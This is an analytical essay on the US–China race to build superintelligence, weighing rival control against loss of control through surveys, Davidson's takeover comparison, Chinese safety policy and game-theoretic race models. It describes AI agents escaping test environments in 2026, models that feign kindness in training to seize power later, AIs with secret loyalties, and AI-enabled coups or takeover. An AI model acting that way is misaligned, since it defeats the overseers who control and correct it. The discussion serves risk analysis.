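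The researchers caution that people answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably and that probably few would act on these answers. Translation may have changed the meaning of the questions. The samples came from online survey platforms, where some people click quickly to earn more per hour, and did not represent whole populations. Agreement with individual statements was much higher than the share of people who agreed consistently, especially outside the West, which suggests that many people gave inconsistent answers.

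In the discussion, Wei Dai questioned the Chinese data. He had seen a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The researchers explained that this table included almost everyone, including careless respondents. After filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. Dai answered that such a large change suggested Chinese participants had been less careful than Western ones, so even the filtered data might be less reliable for China.

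One of the researchers replied that random clicking would rarely produce the required combination of answers, since "Forever" was the last of 11 options. The share of consistent supporters also changed little when the researchers included people who had failed the attention checks.

That is a reasonable defence of the finding that some people hold these views, but a weaker one of the difference between the countries. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country had only about 180, and a gap of five or six percentage points between samples of that size could be due to chance. The respondents also don't run governments. The survey gives some reason to worry about anyone who might control a superintelligence, but very little reason to think a Chinese leader would be especially likely to create a hell.

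### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

Davidson reaches a negative v through a broader argument that doesn't depend on fanatics. In a 2025 Forethought research note that he describes as rough, he compares a world where a person or small group uses AI to take over with one where an AI takes over by itself. He first compares the average human with the average AI, then asks how the comparison changes once one of them has seized power.

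Davidson expects AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than humans do. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and ordinary life still does when they can get away with it. Developers, by contrast, deliberately reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest. They can also monitor a system's behaviour much more closely than a society can monitor its members, and can inspect some of its reasoning. Davidson thought the AI models of the time were already kinder, more patient and less selfish than most people.

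An AI that has taken over is unrepresentative of AIs in general, since its takeover suggests that its training went badly wrong. This evidence matters more for AI than for humans because people know less about what future AIs will value, so the range of possible values is wider.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose each human and each AI has a score for how good its values are. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and only humans and AIs that score below 30 seize power.

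| | Average score | Standard deviation (spread) | Average score of those that seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | About 26 |
| AI systems | 60 | 30 | About 14 |

AIs have better values than humans on average, but the AIs that take over have worse values on average than the humans who do. This is because values vary more among AIs, so more AIs fall far below the cutoff under which an agent takes over.

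Davidson then argues that this correction is too strong, because an AI that wanted good things for the world might still seize power if it were willing to break rules to get them. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction and respect others' rights, but only moderate evidence that it wanted something terrible. He also doubts that its goals would be very alien, because humans and AI systems seem to use similar concepts and developers will try hard to teach the systems good values.

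The same kind of correction makes the human look worse too. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and someone who seizes control of the world is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a person might also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely for an AI. But people often behave badly to gain power or wealth, so a ruler who already had both might treat others better.

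He adds that a superintelligence clever enough to take over would probably avoid disastrous mistakes, although a human who followed its advice could avoid them too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson's main doubt is about how companies will train future systems. If most training consists of completing tasks for automatic rewards, systems may come to care mainly about efficiency and finishing the task. Such an AI might fill the universe with activity that has almost no value to anyone. He still expects some training in kindness to have an effect, so the AI would waste much of the future but not all of it.

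### Replies about the spread of AI values

One commenter accepted Davidson's argument only if alignment turns out to be easy, because an AI that escaped control might then still have fairly good values. If alignment is hard, a takeover is more likely and the AI that takes over would have worse values. The commenter expected companies to rely more on rewards for results, which would make alignment harder.

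A second reply challenges the claim that AI goals would be recognisably human. Researchers have found many cases in which a system learned a goal its trainers did not intend. In one medical example, a system learned to identify rulers in photographs instead of tumours. People could understand that mistake once they found it, but the commenter expects the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise. He admits that he has no strong evidence for this.

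The most serious objection is to Davidson's starting point. Because training rewards only behaviour, a system with terrible goals that was clever enough to understand its situation would act kindly throughout training to gain power later. If so, the kindness of present models is weak evidence of a superintelligence's values, and there may be no reason to give AI systems the higher average score.

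Davidson's own doubts about training are more credible because the agents that broke out of tests in 2026 fit his description of systems trained mainly to succeed at tasks.

Another reply would raise L. A commenter pointed out that alignment work makes a difference in worlds where developers only just succeed or only just fail. Racing also makes a difference in those worlds. If haste turns a near success into a near failure, the relevant L is the value of that near failure. This might be higher than the value of an average AI takeover, because an AI that narrowly escaped control would be more likely to have kept some human values than one whose training failed completely. A higher L lowers v. But haste could also cause a complete failure by leading developers to skip important safety work, so the adjustment may be small.

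Davidson's conclusion may not fully apply to a rival country, because he has in mind a person or small group seizing the world, and a government may contain officials who restrain its leader. But under rival control, the government has already used superintelligence to dominate others, so at least some of his correction applies. He gives a good reason not to assume that any human ruler would be better than any AI. His case for a negative v is much weaker, because it requires confidence about the values of systems that nobody has built.

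### How ethical assumptions move v

People would choose different values for v even if they knew everything about the three outcomes. The table uses invented numbers. Its first row assumes that rival control is half as good as success by one's own side and that loss of control has no value. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | O | R | L | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
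| Liberty is an extra good | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Subjection is a harm in itself | 100 | −50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| The escaped AI's world has some value | 100 | 50 | 15 | 0.41 |
| The escaped AI creates great suffering | 100 | 50 | −50 | 0.67 |
| There is a 40% chance of recovery from rival control | 100 | 66 | 0 | 0.66 |

Someone who counts only people alive today might think first about whether those people survive. If losing control would kill them all and a rival would let most of them live tolerably, v is fairly high. This person would care a great deal about whether the rival regime's first years are violent, but hardly at all about whether it lasts 50 years or a million.

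Counting future people makes all the stakes larger but doesn't determine whether v is high or low. A rival that filled the galaxy with contented subjects might achieve 80% of the value one's own side would, for a v of 0.8, if value depends on how many people live reasonably happy lives. But v could be close to 0 if value depends on reaching the best kinds of future and the rival would prevent that forever.

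People who value liberty for itself usually set v lower than those who look only at wellbeing, as the essay on the CCP acknowledges. But if liberty is only a good that rival control lacks, adding it to O lowers v without making it negative, because the dead have no liberty either. A person who would rather lose control and die than live under a comfortable dictatorship has to think that subjection is bad enough to outweigh everything good in the lives that remain. Many people have risked death for freedom, but they were usually choosing for themselves and hoping that someone would survive to enjoy it.

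Valuing AI minds can raise L, since a superintelligence that replaced humanity might have worthwhile experiences or create other beings that did. In one EA Forum exchange, a participant guessed that an AI takeover would preserve 10–30% of the value of a future under human control, and another put the value of unaligned AI built soon at 15% of that of aligned AI. Raising L matters most to someone who already thinks very badly of the rival. Using 15% lowers v only from 0.50 to 0.41 in the table, but if rival control were worth 10 instead of 50, v would fall from 0.10 to about −0.06.

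That value is not guaranteed, though. Paul Christiano has argued that people who think of AI systems as humanity's children could just as accurately compare them to corporations, which pursue profit whether or not anyone benefits. An AI system might also have no experiences, or it might create minds that suffer, in which case L would be negative and rival control would look better by comparison. The rival might also mistreat AI minds, which would lower R. Including AI minds can therefore move v in either direction.

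The chance of recovery almost always raises v when losing control means extinction. As a commenter on Davidson's note observed, people living under a terrible regime might still change it, whereas extinction removes that chance. In the table, a 40% chance of recovery to a future worth 90 raises R from 50 to 66. The effect is larger for a worse regime: if its rule were worth 5, the same chance would raise v from 0.05 to 0.39.

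That calculation treats the years before recovery as negligible, which is reasonable only for someone who cares about a very long future. For people alive today, a regime that collapsed after a century would be little different from a permanent one. If some humans survived a loss of control, they might also recover, which would raise L and reduce the advantage of human tyranny over loss of control.

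## Whether it matters who builds it

The developer's identity can change both the chance of losing control (p for one's own side, r for the rival) and what people do with a superintelligence that stays under control (worth 1 in their own side's hands, v in the rival's). The advantage of one's own side being first splits into these two parts:

(1 − p) − (1 − r)v = (r − p) + (1 − r)(1 − v)

The first part, r − p, is the benefit of safer development. The second is the benefit of better use, which counts only when the rival would have kept control. The probabilities in the table are invented, and v is 0.5 throughout.

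| | p | r | Safer development | Better use | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is more careless | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rival is more careful | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both would probably fail, but the rival is more careful | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

In the first two rows, how the rival would use superintelligence matters more than how carefully it would build it. In the last row, a person should prefer that the rival build it first, even though they think its rule would be only half as good, because the rival is three times as likely to keep control. These totals don't show that racing is worthwhile, since racing also changes p and r.

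Arguments about China often use evidence about one part to draw conclusions about the other. Someone might start with censorship and prison camps, which are reasons for a low v, and conclude that a Chinese superintelligence would be more likely to escape. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion started by a citizen of neither country, separates the two parts by asking first whether a country's AI companies are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence, and then what its leaders would do with one.

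### Why a Chinese lead might raise the risk

The commenter thought China did badly on that question. They asked where its equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes were, which Chinese companies had published detailed plans for handling dangerous systems, and whether any of those companies' employees had resigned over safety. A developer with no plan for aligning superintelligence is presumably less likely to align it.

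Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. It also cites a test in which an American government centre used a common technique for getting round safeguards on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

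These figures are weaker evidence about r than they seem. The first measures openness, and a company could run tests without publishing them. The second measures misuse rather than loss of control, because a model that helps a criminal is still doing what its user wants. But a company that hasn't dealt with easy problems probably hasn't made much progress on harder ones.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of a large AI conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese developers told them that they generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. Loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Several people also argued that American limits on chip sales make Chinese AI less safe, because companies short of computing power cut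 back on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, a policy meant to keep America ahead also raises r.

China would probably also have a narrower lead than America would. America has much more computing power, so a Chinese company that got ahead could expect American companies to catch up quickly and would have little time to stop for safety work. The same would apply to any country that overtook a rival with much more computing power, whatever its culture or government.

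The gap in research may matter less than its size suggests. Much alignment research is public, so Chinese developers can use it. America's larger effort lowers p only if it produces methods that work on superintelligence, and Anthropic's head of alignment says the company has no plan for that yet.

Another argument is that censorship makes Chinese AI more dangerous, because training a model to give false accounts of political events might teach it to deceive people in general. A search for evidence of this, published on LessWrong in June 2026, found none. In one comparison of openly available models, a Chinese model had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two American models had rates of 47% and 59%. In an older study based on a game with hidden roles, two American models were better at deception than any of the Chinese models. Neither study is much evidence about superintelligence,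 but they give no reason to raise r.

### What Chinese policy now covers

Some of the commenter's questions now have better answers. Chinese officials appear to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough to plan for it, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 article in The Straits Times. A version of the article in The Standard (2026) adds details of recent rules for AI agents.

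| Date | Step | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | A counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| September 2025 | Second framework | A sudden leap in AI's intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control |
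| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | "Operational loss of control", and developers' duty to detect and block improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Third framework | AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control |

The frameworks are not laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the second was not binding, although it might preview later standards and regulations. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for vigilance about self-improving AI, but the framework still makes promoting AI innovation the top priority. In a separate paper on the safety association, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks while investing heavily in AI.

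Official attention is also uneven. Graylin and colleagues report that regulators still use "safety" mainly to mean security and control of information. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

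Chinese officials now appear to discuss loss of control more seriously than many Americans assume, while Chinese companies appear to do less about it than the leading American ones. If both countries develop AI in the same way and at the same speed, this supports an r somewhat, but not enormously, above p. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a restricted test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, much as OpenAI's agents had escaped theirs in July.

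### Whether the Party would stop a dangerous AI

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, suggested a reason r might be lower than p. He said the Communist Party fears that somebody, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to take its power, so it wants a way to stop everything. Shih pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of cybersecurity, who said China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were.

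Shih expected the Party to assign people in government agencies and companies to stop an AI system if necessary. He was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters could already do this, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

The LessWrong essay builds on these remarks by arguing that if the Party cares mainly about keeping power, it has a strong motive to stop an AI that could take power from it, however bad the Party's other motives are. The essay also says that the Chinese government already lets other goals slow down AI. For example, it has refused American chips to protect its own chip industry and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train systems unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

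Officials' motive for shutting AI down is believable, but they may react to the wrong signs. When Patel asked what would make them do it, Shih's example was AI spreading content about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. A superintelligence trying to escape would have good reason to avoid politically sensitive material, so officials could watch it closely and still believe it was loyal.

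Since that interview, Chinese officials' concerns have moved closer to the real danger. The Standard reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, urged vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

The Party's love of power could also lead it to take risks. A commenter on the essay suggested that the Party might use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than human officials can. A government that fears losing power would be tempted to give such a system wide access to its police and army. If the system were secretly misaligned, that access could let it take over.

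Leaders can also stop a dangerous project only if they learn about the danger. The essay cites Chernobyl as a warning that officials in authoritarian systems often ignore problems or fix them superficially, because reporting one can end a career. A worried engineer in China would have to tell the right superiors privately and hope that they listened. Another commenter in the discussion of Chinese and American AGI cited China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID.

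Local officials' incentives make this worse. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. An official who shut down a successful local AI company because of a puzzling test result would do badly on at least the first three. Shih himself noted that some senior officials owe their posts to their dependence on Xi, and may be trusted because they aren't very good.

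American employees and journalists can raise the alarm publicly, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. This may make America better at noticing problems, although leading AI companies in both countries keep much of their work secret. But a public warning lowers p only if somebody with the power to stop a project acts on it, and China may be better at stopping a project once its leaders are convinced. It isn't obvious which advantage matters more, and an AI that escaped within hours would leave little time to use either.

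Another argument for a lower r is that Beijing could end competition between its own companies, while America's leading developers race each other as well as China. So far Beijing hasn't done this. Graylin and colleagues found that the number of Chinese models on show had fallen sharply in a year, but they describe this as market consolidation. Local governments still compete to attract AI companies.

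Many Chinese developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Beijing can order a company to switch off its service, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Party could therefore shut down the most dangerous models only if developers kept them private.

The US government could also take charge of American AI and end the domestic race, so central control is a poor reason to prefer a Chinese lead. In either country, putting one organisation in charge would make it easier for its leader to seize power.

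### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's paper is mostly about what governments would do with AI that they control. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies use the time to set international rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster, gains a stronger cyber force and sells cheap AI systems around the world.

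The paper's central argument is that powerful AI could end authoritarian rulers' dependence on human enforcers and let them repress people on a much larger scale. The Chinese Communist Party already uses facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and it has exported such technology to other autocrats. Anthropic concludes that democratically elected governments should be responsible for shaping the most advanced AI.

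Wang (2026) warns in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese models have the Party's information controls built in, so people in other countries who use them may absorb Beijing's preferred accounts of the world. China also promotes international AI rules that emphasise state control and offer few commitments to individual rights.

These are good reasons to think v is below 1, but they don't show that it is near 0. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for influence and rejects the idea of a race with a finishing line. The harms it describes are serious but much less severe than lasting domination.

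An American lead would also do little for people in China. In Anthropic's better scenario, China gets models like America's 2028 ones in 2029 or 2030. The Party could then automate repression at home, a year or two later than it otherwise would have. Anthropic hopes America would use its lead to influence Beijing, but it has to explain why a government would give up tools it considers essential to its survival.

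The paper includes a separate argument about p. If Chinese companies were close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The same would be true if American companies were close behind, so on its own this argument supports a wide Chinese lead as much as a wide American one.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which include tighter restrictions on chips and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but the paper is not an independent comparison of the two systems.

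### Power grabs at home

The paper's argument about human enforcers also applies to America, though the paper does not discuss whether someone might use superintelligence to end democracy there. An obedient AI system might carry out illegal orders from a president that many soldiers and officials might refuse.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the people most likely to attempt this as the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It identifies three risk factors:

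- AI workers could be loyal to a single leader instead of the law.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities needed for a coup.

Davidson, one of the researchers behind this work, described how it might happen in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, assuming that the alignment problem had largely been solved. Today hundreds of people help develop a leading AI model, and some would probably notice if their boss tried to make it serve him personally. Once AI systems can do the research, one person at the top might be able to do this alone. If the first system were secretly loyal to that person, it could build the same loyalty into its successors, which would then spread through the government, the economy and the army.

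The leader could also use AI to plan the takeover. Davidson estimates that diverting 1% of a future company's computing power could provide the equivalent of a million highly capable people working on the plan.

Davidson distinguishes three routes to power. Someone could take over the existing army, build a new force with AI, or win an election and gradually remove the limits on their own power. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though few happened in mature democracies. He thinks that pattern may not hold in future, because armies full of AI systems would have new weaknesses. His example of the third route is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power.

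He also argues from history that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because countries gained from having educated, free citizens. If AI does most of the work, a government could prosper without such citizens, which would weaken one of the reasons rulers have had to share power.

America and China are still not equally bad places to build superintelligence. An American ruler would have to overcome courts, elections, a free press and state governments, whereas China already has one-party rule. One commenter in the discussion of Chinese and American AGI pointed out that American voters might also get several chances to change direction before anyone could lock in a political order. How much these protections help depends on whether they can work as fast as the technology changes.

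Winning the race is worth less if it could lead to a takeover at home, and racing could make such a takeover more likely by concentrating AI in one secret project. In the earlier worked example, suppose democratic control is worth 1, a dictatorship in either country is worth 0.4, and losing control is worth 0. If a domestic takeover is impossible, racing has an expected value of about 0.61 and restraint about 0.56. If the chance of a domestic takeover after an American success is 40% with racing and 10% with restraint, the values fall to about 0.47 and 0.53. With restraint's chance still at 10%, racing has the higher expected value only if its own chance is below about 23%.

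A commenter on LessWrong adds that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would have to trust the AI with enormous power and could not easily use other people to check it. The attempt could therefore make it easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. If so, the political institutions that prevent a coup also help prevent loss of control.

### Swapping the names

One way to test the case for an American lead is to imagine a Chinese official making the same case for China. The official could argue that superintelligence might let one country dominate the rest, and that America already has the strongest models and uses AI for war and espionage. The official could add that American companies keep building even though they admit they might lose control, and that America restricts China's access to chips to preserve its lead. The official could then conclude that China must get ahead and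 negotiate safety rules from a position of strength.

Chinese officials and state media already make parts of this argument publicly. According to The Straits Times, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. CNA's version of the article (2026) quotes the state newspaper Global Times accusing Anthropic of defending America's "monopolistic hegemony". But Beijing does not publicly conclude that China must win. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman calling for international governance, with the United Nations in the main role.

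| Premise of the American argument | After swapping the names |
|---|---|
| Whoever is first might dominate everyone else | Equally strong |
| The rival already uses AI for hacking and war | Still largely true |
| The rival's developers are careless about safety | Partly true: American companies test and publish more, but their agents have also escaped |
| The rival's leaders face no free elections or independent courts | False |
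| Our own people should be in charge | Equally strong |

The premises that support both countries equally cannot show which one should lead. The fourth premise does not support them equally, so the impartial case for America rests mainly on it.

The last premise expresses national partiality. Many people think governments have special duties to their own citizens. If so, an American official may set v low for the sake of Americans, and a Chinese official may do the same for the sake of Chinese citizens. This partiality gives Brazilians and Nigerians no reason to side with either official.

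About 4% of the world's people live in America, 17% in China and 79% elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winning country's citizens get a future worth 100 and the losing country's citizens get one worth 20. Everyone else gets 60 if America wins and 50 if China does, and losing control is worth 0. Averaged over everyone alive today, an American victory is worth about 55 and a Chinese one about 57. The Chinese figure is slightly higher because China has more people. For a Chinese victory to be worth half as much as an American one (v = 0.5), it would have to leave everyone else with a future worth only about 12.

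An impartial argument for America building superintelligence first must therefore show that its institutions would protect foreigners too. Elections give leaders a reason to care about voters, but foreigners can't vote. Courts and a free press may still help foreigners by exposing abuses abroad, and Americans can campaign against their government's conduct. One participant in the discussion of Chinese and American AGI said that "America First" is at least controversial among American intellectuals, whereas people in China had seemed puzzled that a country would follow any other policy. That impression came from a limited number of conversations, so it is weak evidence.

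Supporting America because of its institutions commits people to more than supporting it as a nation does. Someone who wants America to lead because its leaders must obey courts and voters should oppose any programme that lets a president or company head command superintelligence alone, even if the programme would help America win. They should also be willing to share control with other democracies, and to withdraw their support if America stopped being a democracy.

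## What happens when both sides reason this way

A Chinese official can follow the same reasoning as an American one, and each knows that the other can. An official who assumes the rival's effort is fixed can therefore choose a policy that leaves their own side worse off.

In the worked example, with v at 0.5, America's expected value was 0.62 from racing and about 0.59 from restraint. Those figures assumed that racing would raise America's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, which it can do only if China doesn't race just as hard. If China does, America's chance stays at 50%, and haste on both sides raises the chance of losing control to 35% for America and 45% for China. America's expected value then falls to about 0.46, lower than under restraint, because America is no more likely to finish first and whoever builds superintelligence is more likely to lose control of it.

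America couldn't fix this by slowing down unilaterally. If slowing down cut its chance of losing control to 15% but left it only a 20% chance of finishing first, its expected value would fall to about 0.39. Whatever China does, America does better by racing, yet it would do better if neither country raced than if both did. If China's figures look similar, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

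*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simpler example, in which nuclear weapons cost 1 to build and a country that gets them first can take 2 from its opponent. If only one country builds them, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build them, each loses 1. Each country does better by building them whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built them.

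Whether the AI race has this structure depends on what a country gains by holding back. Formal models of the race lead to different conclusions largely because they are based on different assumptions about that gain.

### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

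A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. Since the scale runs from 0 for disaster to 1 for the team's own success, v is 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

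In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real AI research, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose n teams all have safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, each time the cut turns a loss into a win.
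- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own safety level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Real teams might get there gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

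The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, abandoning every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | v | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
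| 5 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the one-sided formula, v affected only how a person weighed the outcomes. Here it also affects how likely those outcomes are, because teams that dread each other's success take more risks to prevent it. With two teams that know nothing about capability, lowering v from 0.5 to 0.25 on both sides raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, which correspond to a negative v, but an enmity of 1.5 in the same formula gives a 67% chance of disaster.

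A government can therefore make itself safer by persuading its rival that losing would be tolerable, even if its own opinion of the rival doesn't change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also favour steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. In their model, doubling μ from 1 to 2, which makes capability matter more, cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 33% for two bitter rivals who each know only their own capability.

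### Whether it helps to know how close the rival is

The table's most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only enough of a margin to discourage the second-place team. Its safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, traces part of this result to the earlier model's extreme assumption that a team with even a minutely higher score wins for certain. The draft adds luck, so that a small lead only improves a team's chances. Learning the rival's capability then has two opposite effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close take fewer safety precautions.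 When small leads are less decisive, the first effect is larger, and it is usually safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Their assumption is more realistic for ordinary AI development, where a company can fall behind for months and then catch up with a new idea. The original assumption might become more realistic during an intelligence explosion, if a lead of a few weeks grew too quickly for anyone to close. So information about a rival could make a race less intense at first but more intense in its final stage.

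Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk usually rises, partly because teams that are behind tend to be the least careful. Each team also has less reason to be careful, because its precautions reduce only the risk from its own system.

### More competitors and more resources

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case in the table except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

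*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead of countries. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause doom. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

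In the model, companies can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is smaller than a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. A subsidy or a limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another.

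Competition among a country's own companies complicates its choice between racing and restraint. A government that speeds up its AI industry by helping new companies enter may increase the risk of losing control of AI, even if its foreign rival does nothing. Merging companies could lower that risk, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. But a merger would also raise the risk of a takeover at home.

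### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out

Under certain assumptions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether the two sides stop, though it seems natural to expect that a terrible enough one would frighten them both into stopping.

Let d be the chance of disaster and C its cost, both the same whoever is first. Let W be the value of winning safely and L the value of losing safely. The expected values are:

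Going first = (1 − d)W − dC

Going second = (1 − d)L − dC

Both sides suffer the disaster equally, so subtracting the second line from the first removes it:

Advantage of going first = (1 − d)(W − L)

If d is 30%, W is 1 and L is 0.2, going first is better by 0.56, whether C is 10 or 10,000. A larger C still brings v closer to 1, which would normally rule out running even a small extra risk of disaster to win. But going first adds no extra risk here, so even a slight preference for winning is enough to favor going first.

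The severity of the disaster, C, matters again if holding back changes the chance of disaster, d. Suppose that letting the rival go first would lower d from 30% to 20%, perhaps because the rival would no longer need to hurry. The advantage of going first becomes 0.54 − 0.1C, so holding back is better if C is above 5.4. If the rival is careless and d would rise to 40%, the advantage of going first is 0.58 + 0.1C, so a worse disaster is a stronger reason to race.

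This also explains why the harm from a disaster still matters in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The value of beating an equally careful rival, se, depends on that harm only through e. But the teams choose how careful to be, and a team that cuts its precautions makes disaster more likely if it wins. In the terms used here, enmity (e) is (W − L)/(W + C), so a worse disaster lowers enmity, which makes the teams more careful.

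### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around the vanishing cost. Two countries are about to be able to deploy AGI. If V is the value of AGI, π the chance that it is aligned, S the share of the benefit that goes to whoever is second, D the cost of catastrophe to each country and I the cost of the investment, then the payoffs are:

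First = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second = SπV − (1 − π)D

The cost of catastrophe, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Going first is better once V exceeds I/(π(1 − 2S)). But a country expects to gain from deploying AGI only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/(π(1 − S)). Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more if the rival deploys it.

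For example, suppose the chance of alignment is 70%, the investment is 1, the loss from a catastrophe is 10 and the loser's share is 0. Countries race once AGI is worth more than about 1.4, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than about 5.7. If AGI is worth 3, going first has an expected value of −1.9 and going second −3. Raising the loss from a catastrophe to 100 leaves the first threshold at 1.4 and moves the second to about 44, so a worse catastrophe deters no one and widens the range of values at which countries race despite an expected loss. With the original loss of 10, a planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until AGI was worth 10.

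Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides not to launch a nuclear first strike can expect peace to continue, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason to wait. In the AGI race, a country that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

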